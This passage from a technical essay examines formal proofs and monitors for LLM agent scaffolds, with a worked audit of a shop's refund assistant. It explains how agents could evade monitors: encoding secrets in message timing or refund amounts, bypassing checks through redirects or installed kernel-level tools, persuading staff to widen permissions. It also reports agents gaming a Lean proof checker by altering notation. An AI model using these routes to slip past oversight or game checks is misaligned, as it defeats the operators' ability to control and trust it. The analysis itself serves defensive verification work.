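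A provider can delay cached answers to hide their speed, but delaying only the first piece is not enough. Suppose the pieces of a cached answer are ready after 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 seconds, and an uncached answer would start after 0.5 seconds. If the provider holds back only the first piece until then, all four pieces leave at once, and the burst reveals that the answer was cached. *Mirage* (2026) delays the whole sequence by the same amount, so the pieces leave after 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 seconds. It delays only traffic that it classifies as a possible attack, so its protection depends on that classification.

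Running the model on one's own hardware removes the provider as a reader, but other users of the same machine may remain. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes an unprivileged program that ran on one graphics processor and, by timing its own work, estimated the length of the answers a language model was producing on another processor in the same server. The model had to keep part of its data in the server's main memory, and the estimates depend on separating one answer cleanly from the next. The method worked on models from three families.

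### An observation model with time and size

*The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) separates the communication system from an observation model, which describes what an analyst at a given point in the network can record. We can use the same separation for scaffolds. Let o be a function that takes a complete run and returns what the observer sees of it. Secrecy means that, for every function ω that stands for the model, o returns the same result whatever the secret is.

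Whether a program satisfies this depends on o. Suppose the shop wants to keep secret which customers it suspects of fraud:

```
1  answer := call_model(ticket)
2  if suspected(customer):
3      second := call_model(ticket + answer)
4  show("Thank you. We will write to you tomorrow.")
```

If o returns only the text the customer sees, the proof succeeds, because the text is always the same. If o returns the times, lengths and directions of the packets between the shop and the provider, it fails, because a suspected customer causes two requests instead of one. The customer may notice too, since the reply takes longer. The event show(text) can't express this difference, because both runs contain the same event and only its time differs.

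One repair is to make the second call for every customer and ignore its result when there is no suspicion. The requests are then equal in both cases. To conclude that the times and lengths are equal as well, the proof needs a stronger assumption than the one about answers:

```
assume: if request = request′ then answer = answer′
        and the packets have the same times and lengths
```

This assumption is false with a shared cache, because the time also depends on what other people have sent. It becomes reasonable if we compare two runs in which everybody else sends the same requests at the same times.

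When the answers depend on the secret, the scaffold has to make the packets uniform. It could pad every reply to 2,000 bytes and send it in one piece exactly 60 seconds after the ticket arrives. If the model needs longer or writes more, the customer gets a standard message of the same size instead. The observer's record of the reply is then the same for every possible answer, so this proof needs no assumption about the model. But every customer waits a minute, and replies can't be streamed. McDonald and Bar Or describe padding to a uniform size at a fixed rate as strong protection that adds considerable bandwidth use and delay.

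The result holds only for the connection the observer is watching. Padding the reply protects the connection between the shop and the customer. On the connection to the provider, the scaffold can pad its requests, but only the provider can pad its responses. The shop's web page would also have to hide the length of the customer's message.

### Meanings that the model of events doesn't contain

An event model can include time and size but omit what a message means. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) studies monitors that check an agent's network, file and program operations against a contract. The monitor's record of a network request includes the destination, port, method and size, but not the transmitted text. The paper's argument about hidden messages applies to the shop as follows.

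1. In one run, the assistant sends the courier a harmless text of 200 bytes. In another, it sends a text of the same length, at the same time, that contains the secret discount code.
2. The monitor's records of the two runs are identical.
3. The monitor decides only on the basis of its record, so it either allows both messages or blocks both.
4. No such monitor can therefore allow the harmless text and stop the leak.

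The same holds for any requirement that distinguishes between two runs with matching records. David and colleagues also explain why recording a quantity isn't enough. Their events have timestamps, but the core contract has no rule about time, so an agent could encode data in the delays between permitted requests. Preventing this requires making the timing uniform or adding rules about it.

If the event contained the full text, the monitor could block every text that contains "4711", but it wouldn't recognize the code written in words or spelled out by the first letters of a sentence. Replacing free text with a narrow type doesn't help either. Suppose the model knows the four-digit discount code, and refunds are in whole euros. Each ticket then has 101 possible outcomes, a refund of 1 to 100 euros or none, so two tickets have 101 × 101 = 10,201, more than the 10,000 possible codes. A customer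 can agree with whoever manipulated the model on which pair of outcomes stands for which code, and then read the code from two tickets. This works although every amount passes line 4 and the scaffold writes all the messages itself.

The only repair that covers every encoding is to keep the code out of the requests, as in the secrecy proof. Under that proof's assumptions, the amounts and outcomes of all tickets then don't depend on the code, so nobody has to recognize the encoding. The scaffold's own decisions, such as when to make a second call, must not depend on the code either.

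## How published proofs about agents state these conditions

A verifier can prove that no request contains the discount code, because the scaffold's own code builds every request. It can't examine the provider's servers or the software meant to block a network connection, so a proof about a working agent has to make assumptions about them. Three works from 2026 state their assumptions precisely enough to compare with the type, frame, event, outcome and observation conditions.

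### A Dafny method without a body

Moon and Varshney verified PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines in which an agent is a graph. Each node does one piece of work, and the label of the action it emits determines which node runs next. Leaving out a precondition on the state, the model call looks like this in their Dafny code:

```
method {:extern} GetActionFromLLM(c: Constants, v: Variables)
  returns (action: Action)
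```

`extern` means that other code supplies the method's body, and without an `ensures` clause the result may be any `Action`. The declaration also has no `modifies` clause, which means that the method changes no existing object. With no body to check, Dafny assumes this is true. The declaration is therefore equivalent to "havoc answer", including the unstated frame condition.

`Action` has four variants. The policy lets the agent read files only inside a configured folder, call only listed tools, and take a limited number of steps.

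To state their theorem, Moon and Varshney describe the framework as a system in which an action a in state s can produce an event e and a new state s′. They also write a simpler, abstract system with the same actions. A policy judges each step by looking at s, a, e and s′. If the framework rejects an action, the step has an event without effect, so the policy restricts what the framework does as well as what it logs. Theorem 3.2 has two assumptions:

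1. In the abstract system, every step satisfies the policy, whatever sequence of actions the model emits.
2. Every step of the framework corresponds to an abstract step with the same action and a related event, and if the abstract step satisfies its policy, so does the real one.

Every step of the framework therefore satisfies the policy, whichever function from histories to actions represents the model. The proof applies the matching argument for the general theorem by replaying the real run's actions in the abstract system.

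Dafny checks both assumptions. Corollary 3.3 extends the result to the running program under another assumption, which Dafny does not check. If every externally visible effect of the program corresponds to an event in the model, then all these effects satisfy the policy. In practice, the verified loop must be the only permitted route for effects, a requirement Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. The theorem does not cover effects from direct Python calls, open network or file access, or operating system bugs unless they pass through that loop.

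The trusted base also contains the policy, the mappings between the two systems, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and the code that turns the model's text into an `Action`. Dafny compiles the verified source to Python. Moon and Varshney ran the compiled program on a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. No proof covers concurrency, timing or side channels in the running program, so a theorem of this kind would not rule out overspending by two refund workers sharing a budget.

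The policy itself can also be wrong. In the lemma that Moon and Varshney print, a path counts as inside the folder if it satisfies `StartsWith(path, workspace_root)`. If `StartsWith` compares text and the folder is `/work`, then `/work/../payroll` passes the test even though it leads out of the folder. Unless another component simplifies the path first, the agent can read the payroll while the proof still holds. Dafny can't detect this kind of difference between the policy and what its author intended, which Moon and Varshney call a property-completeness gap.

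### A claim about an empty list

Moon and Varshney found such a gap in their own experiment. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs in a seven-phase pipeline. The step that derived the safety property normally couldn't see the framework's code, because a model that can see the code might write a property that merely describes it. For comparison, they also ran the pipeline without this barrier. They used two workflows, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents before answering, for four runs in total. Dafny verified each path through the graphs in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

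Each proof had to pass three tests before the final verification. It had to be valid Dafny with consistent types, fail when the pipeline stripped the invariant down to almost nothing, and fail when a language model inserted a plausible mistake. All the proofs passed.

In the workflow that retrieves documents, the safety property must control document reads, which the program records in the list `docs_read`. The template for the property had only `tool_calls` and a list of allowed tools. With the barrier, the pipeline recorded each document in `tool_calls`, so the property still restricted documents. Without the barrier, the model found no counterpart to `docs_read` in the template and left `tool_calls` empty throughout. The proof succeeded because "every tool call is on the allowed list" is true of an empty list, but the property restricted nothing.

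The same thing could happen to the refund assistant if the program added each payment to a variable called `disbursed` while the claim was about `paid`. Because `paid` would stay at 0, "paid ≤ 1000" would be true however much money the shop paid out. One can detect this by asking the verifier to prove that `paid` is always 0, which should fail if the program records payments in `paid`. Moon and Varshney recommend a similar check, that every list mentioned in a safety claim is non-empty in some reachable state, but their pipeline doesn't yet include it. Four runs on one small framework aren't enough to show how common the problem is.

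### A monitor in front of every effect

David and colleagues leave the scaffold unverified and put a monitor between the agent and the outside world. Their agents look for security holes in websites, which is legal only with the owner's permission. In their main example, the agent may test subdomains of example.com. It may send only GET and HEAD requests (which ask for data without submitting any), and at most 10,000 of them. It may not access local files or start programs.

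Every attempted effect becomes a network, file or program execution event. The monitor allows an event only if the contract covers its target and its kind, no rule forbids it, the budget is sufficient, and any declared disclosure goes to a permitted recipient. Theorem 6.5 states that for every finite sequence of proposed events, the events the monitor allows satisfy the contract.

The proof takes a few lines, and the proof checker Lean has confirmed it. An empty sequence satisfies the contract, and the monitor adds an event only if the contract allows it after the events so far. Satisfying the contract is defined by the same test, so the theorem nearly restates what the monitor does. Nearly everything else depends on David and colleagues' Effect Observability Assumption, which says that every real effect in the three classes appears as an event and that the monitor receives that event before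 the effect happens. They divide this assumption into three obligations for anyone who deploys the monitor, none of which Lean checks.

- **Event mapping:** each real effect has an event that describes it correctly.
- **Mediation:** each event reaches the monitor before the effect, and nothing can carry out the effect after a refusal.
- **Disclosure:** the event lists every disclosure that the deployment has chosen to model.

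The first is hard because a monitor in the operating system's kernel sees an encrypted connection to a web server but can't tell whether it carries a GET or a POST request. The monitor has to run where the request is still readable, such as in a proxy or in the tool that sends it. Domain names cause a similar problem, because a name can point to a different machine an hour later. David and colleagues translate names into addresses beforehand, keep them for a fixed period and check again if an address changes.

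The mediation obligation can fail when an HTTP library follows redirects automatically, as many do. In the example that David and colleagues give, a permitted page redirects the agent to admin.example-corp.com, which belongs to somebody else. Following the redirect is a new event, and the monitor refuses it. But if the library follows the redirect itself and the monitor checks only the address that the agent passed to the library, the second request goes unchecked.

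An agent may also install new tools. If a tool bypasses the monitor, as a kernel module can, the theorem no longer applies. Screening tools in advance is not reliable, because no program can decide for every tool whether it will ever attempt a forbidden effect. One could write a tool that simulates another program and attempts the effect only if that program halts, so a perfect screening program would solve the halting problem. David and colleagues conclude that new tools must run in a sandbox that sends all their outside effects through the monitor.

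Theorem 9.7 concerns the channels that the events leave out, such as the text of a message. It states that a monitor can enforce a requirement exactly when the monitor's record determines whether the requirement holds and every violation shows in a finite prefix. The theorem takes each of the two directions as a premise, as David and colleagues acknowledge, and Lean confirms only that they combine. The direction that matters for hidden messages also follows from the earlier argument about two messages with identical records.

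### Tool models that include everyone else

Ciliberto and colleagues come closest to the widened call. Their program, the Airlock, checks a proof before each tool call. It describes each tool by a relation D(i, s, s′), which holds for every state s′ that the system may pass through during a call with input i and starting state s, including states that result from changes by other people and programs. The agent's proof must show that all these states satisfy the contract and that D allows at least one state. The second requirement rules out a tool model that works like the `assume(false)` stub.

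While the language model is working, the Airlock repeatedly runs a control step that reads the state and intervenes if necessary. Each request for a tool call includes the state reading it is based on and the maximum number n of control steps that may pass before the call starts. The proof must cover every state reachable from that reading within n control steps. Suppose that the refund budget has 50 euros left, other workers can book at most 10 euros per control step, and n is 2. If we ignore bookings during the payment itself, the agent can prove that a refund of 30 euros is safe, but not one of 40.

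The main theorem is that, under seven assumptions, the contract protects the parties at every instant, for every agent and every sequence of requests.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| A1, sound checking | the proof checker accepts only true statements |
| A2, coverage | each tool model includes every state that the real call can reach, even if it never returns |
| A3, initialization and control | the control step starts the contract only in a permitted state and keeps it in permitted states |
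| A4, execution integrity | operations follow each other without gaps, and the call that runs is the one whose proof the Airlock checked |
| A5, fidelity | the recorded state remains a true description of the world |
| A6, adequacy | if the recorded state respects the contract, the world is safe in the sense that the parties intended |
| A7, isolation | the agent affects the world only through calls that the Airlock runs |

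A1 and A4 rule out an attack that has occurred elsewhere. Ciliberto and colleagues report that agents exploited a Lean submission system by changing its notation, so that a valid proof no longer proved the intended statement. The Airlock therefore writes the statement itself and takes only the proof from the agent.

No real program satisfies A4 exactly, because a little time passes between two operations. Ciliberto and colleagues handle this by counting the gap as part of the operation before it. If a gap lasts at most t₀, the enlarged model of a tool allows every state that the rest of the world can produce within t₀, starting from a state the original model allows.

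Suppose an agent has a budget of 100 euros and runs cloud jobs that cost up to 2 euros a minute and take up to 5 minutes to stop. The control step may then wait 10 minutes only if the bill so far is at most 100 − 2 × (10 + 5) = 70 euros. If gaps can last up to a minute, the limit falls to 100 − 2 × (10 + 1 + 5) = 68 euros. If a gap could last indefinitely, no limit would be low enough, and the deployment would need a protection that works while the Airlock is paused, such as job permissions that expire unless the Airlock renews them.

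Calls that hang raise a similar problem, because the Airlock runs no control step until the current tool returns and so cannot act on a deadline that passes during a call. The contract must hold at every instant, and one of its clauses can require that an ongoing contract is never past its deadline. If a tool's model allows it to run past the deadline, the call cannot be proved to satisfy this clause, and the Airlock refuses it. The model must therefore limit the tool's running time, and A2 requires the real tool to keep to that limit, for example with a timeout. Even so, the theorem guarantees only that settlement or termination begins by the deadline, and the refund itself may arrive later or fail.

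### What fails without isolation

Suppose the shop's ledger shows 960 euros and the agent, which has somehow obtained the payment token, pays 80 euros without asking the Airlock. The shop has now paid 1,040 euros. According to Ciliberto and colleagues, which assumption fails depends on the ledger.

- If the ledger still shows 960, it no longer describes the world, so A5 fails.
- If the ledger changes to 1,040 and the tool model leaves this state out, A2 fails.
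- If the tool model includes 1,040, no proof can succeed, because the model now contains a violation. If the agent can do this at any time, the Airlock refuses every call. The control step can't keep the contract either, so A3 fails.
- If the contract accepts a ledger of 1,040, A6 fails.

A better tool model therefore can't make up for a missing barrier. With isolation, a single check of each tool model, done without any agent running, holds for all agents. The argument compares the protected part of the system (the world, the recorded state and the running tool) with and without the agent.

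1. No step of the agent changes the protected part.
2. What everything else can do to the protected part depends only on the protected part.
3. Take any run with an agent and delete the agent's steps. By 1, the deletion leaves the protected part as it was. By 2, the remaining steps are still possible.
4. Whatever can happen to the protected part with an agent can therefore happen without one.

According to Ciliberto and colleagues, the usual way to satisfy A7 is a sandbox with no network connection, except to the model's provider if the contract allows it. For a hosted model, this exception can make A7 false even when the sandbox works perfectly. Their definition of the agent includes the model and every process it starts, so a tool that the provider runs belongs to the agent. If the request enables a connector to the payment service, the agent can reach that service through the provider.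 The isolation argument therefore also needs a proof about the request settings.

### Proved, assumed or excluded

| Condition | Moon and Varshney | David and colleagues | Ciliberto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | assumed of the parser and connecting code | assumed (event mapping) | checked before each call |
| Frame | assumed in the method's declaration, concurrency excluded | assumed (fixed contract, tamper-proof monitor) | proved for the tool models, whose coverage is assumed |
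| Event | assumed (effect exclusivity) | assumed (effect observability) | assumed (isolation) |
| Outcome | assumed, since the model always returns an action | not needed for safety, progress excluded | proved for safety even if a call hangs, completion excluded |
| Observation | timing, side channels and the meaning of text excluded | message contents and timing excluded | assumed, since the state must record every disclosure that matters |

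All three assume the event condition, which concerns networks, credentials and other companies' servers. None of these appears in the code that the proofs cover. Other theorems from the same year, including those of Zhang and Zhang and of Jiang and colleagues, also rest on unproved assumptions about the deployment.

### Are the guarantees independent of the model?

Moon and Varshney claim in their title that their guarantees are independent of alignment, that is, of whether the model has the goals its developers intended. In the abstract on the conference's website, they also call the guarantee "invariant to model capability over the modeled typed action boundary". This is true of the theorem, because the proof covers every sequence of actions that any model could emit.

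Tests of a model's behavior have to be repeated for every new version, whereas Ciliberto and colleagues point out that one can justify their assumptions before choosing an agent. An engineer can usually find and fix whatever violates an assumption, such as an open port.

The guarantee depends largely on the deployment assumptions. Moon and Varshney overstate their result when they write, in a comparison with other safety methods, that only theirs has its condition formally verified. Dafny verified the refinement, but effect exclusivity is still an assumption, as they acknowledge in their list of limitations.

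Whether a false assumption does harm depends on the model. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that lets a process gain privileges it shouldn't have. It went unnoticed for almost a decade, until April 2026. During that time, a proof that relied on the kernel to isolate an agent would have had a false premise. An agent that didn't know about the flaw wouldn't have exploited it, but one good at finding kernel bugs might have.

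Suppose there is a 2% chance that the shop has overlooked some route to its money. The risk is 0.02% if the model would find and misuse such a route 1% of the time, and 2% if it always would. The guarantee is independent of the model in the sense that the proof and the deployment set the 2% ceiling. The model determines how far below that ceiling the risk is.

Even the ceiling can depend on the model if the model's text reaches the people who run the deployment. The list of allowed tools is part of the trusted base, and a persuasive model might convince an employee to add a tool to it. None of the three theorems covers persuasion, and none of the three works estimates how often its assumptions hold in real deployments. David and colleagues describe a formal model, not an implementation of the monitor.

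### An audit of the refund assistant

Since the assumptions matter so much, the shop should check them for its own configuration. Suppose it looks like this:

- Two workers handle tickets. They send requests to a hosted model without tools, streaming or a stored conversation.
- A database holds `spent` and the list of booked refunds. Workers and the employees' refund form can change them only through a procedure called `book`.
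- A separate program, the payer, has the only payment token. It pays each booked refund, using the ticket number as an idempotency key.
- The workers' containers can connect only to the model's provider, the database and the shop's own web page.

Each worker runs this program:

```
1  left   := 1000 − spent
2  answer := call_model(ticket, left)
3  action := parse(answer)
4  if action is Refund(x) and book(ticket, x):
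5      show("We have booked a refund of " + x + " euros.")
6  else:
7      show("We have passed your request to an employee.")
```

In one indivisible step, `book` checks that 0 < x ≤ 100, that spent + x ≤ 1000 and that the ticket has no booking yet. If so, it stores the booking, adds x to `spent` and returns true. Otherwise it returns false. If line 2 raises an error, the ticket goes back into the queue.

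We want to prove two claims. Claim A is that the shop never pays out more than 1,000 euros through this system. Claim B is that customers read only the two sentences in lines 5 and 7.

| Condition | Question | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Can a response arrive that the proof doesn't cover? | a proof that treats the whole response as arbitrary, and malformed responses from a test server |
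| Frame | Who can change `spent` or the bookings during the call? | the database's list of permissions, and a test with two workers that answer at the same moment |
| Event | Can the call cause a payment? | request settings, network rules, and a search for the payment token outside the payer |
| Outcome | What happens after an error, a timeout or a hang? | fault injection, meaning deliberate failures |
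| Observation | Can a customer read the model's text? | request settings, and a review of every program that displays or forwards the answer |

The shop can check the event condition by reading the network rules and trying to break them. It runs a hostile program in a worker's container with all the worker's credentials. The program tries to reach the payment service, write to `spent` directly, and book 5,000 euros. If every attempt fails, as it should, claim A no longer depends on the worker, because even a parser that runs the model's text as code can only call `book`. Claim B still depends on the parser and the client library, since a hijacked worker can show the customer anything.

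To inject faults, the shop replaces the provider with a test server that returns errors, stops mid-response, or answers after the client has given up. It replaces the payment service with one that pays and then loses the acknowledgement, and it kills workers at every line. Killing a worker between lines 4 and 5 reveals a bug. The ticket returns to the queue, `book` refuses a second booking, and the customer reads that an employee will handle a refund that the shop has already booked. Both claims are still true, but the message is misleading. Having `book` return the stored amount when a ticket already has a booking fixes this.

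Tests like these can't prove that the stub for the model call is wide enough. But if the real system does something that the stub can't do, the stub is wrong, and the shop has to widen it. For this configuration, the result is:

```
repeat any number of times:
    havoc spent, reserved, paid, booked
    assume: paid + reserved = spent ≤ 1000, and reserved ≥ 0
if request enables a tool:       havoc paid
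if request enables streaming:    emit show(any text)
choose outcome from {return, fail, no end}
if outcome = fail:               raise error
if outcome = no end:             wait forever
havoc response
```

`reserved` is the total that the payer has yet to pay, and `booked` is the set of tickets with a booking. The loop represents the other worker, the payer and the employees. For claim B, the write set also contains the list of messages customers have read, and the other worker adds only the two permitted sentences to it. A timeout counts as a failure, with no separate "abandoned" outcome, because a leftover request without tools cannot pay or change anything the claims mention.

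The lines about tools and streaming make the request settings part of the proof. If a programmer enables a connector, the stub allows `paid` to take any value, and the verifier rejects claim A. This is stricter than necessary for a web search, which can't make a payment. If the stub omitted these lines, the verifier would accept the program with or without the connector.

To find out how much depends on each assumption, the shop can delete them one at a time. Without the `assume` line, the verifier finds a run in which the shop has paid 5,000 euros, so claim A depends on the database's permissions and on the payer. The proof also takes for granted that:

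- the provider runs only the tools that a request enables,
- the payment service pays the amount requested, and only once per key,
- the payer stops retrying before the payment service forgets the key,
- the database and the container software work as documented.

The shop has to repeat the audit when any of these settings changes. Changing only the model field in the request doesn't require a new audit, unless the provider has attached new tools to the model by default.
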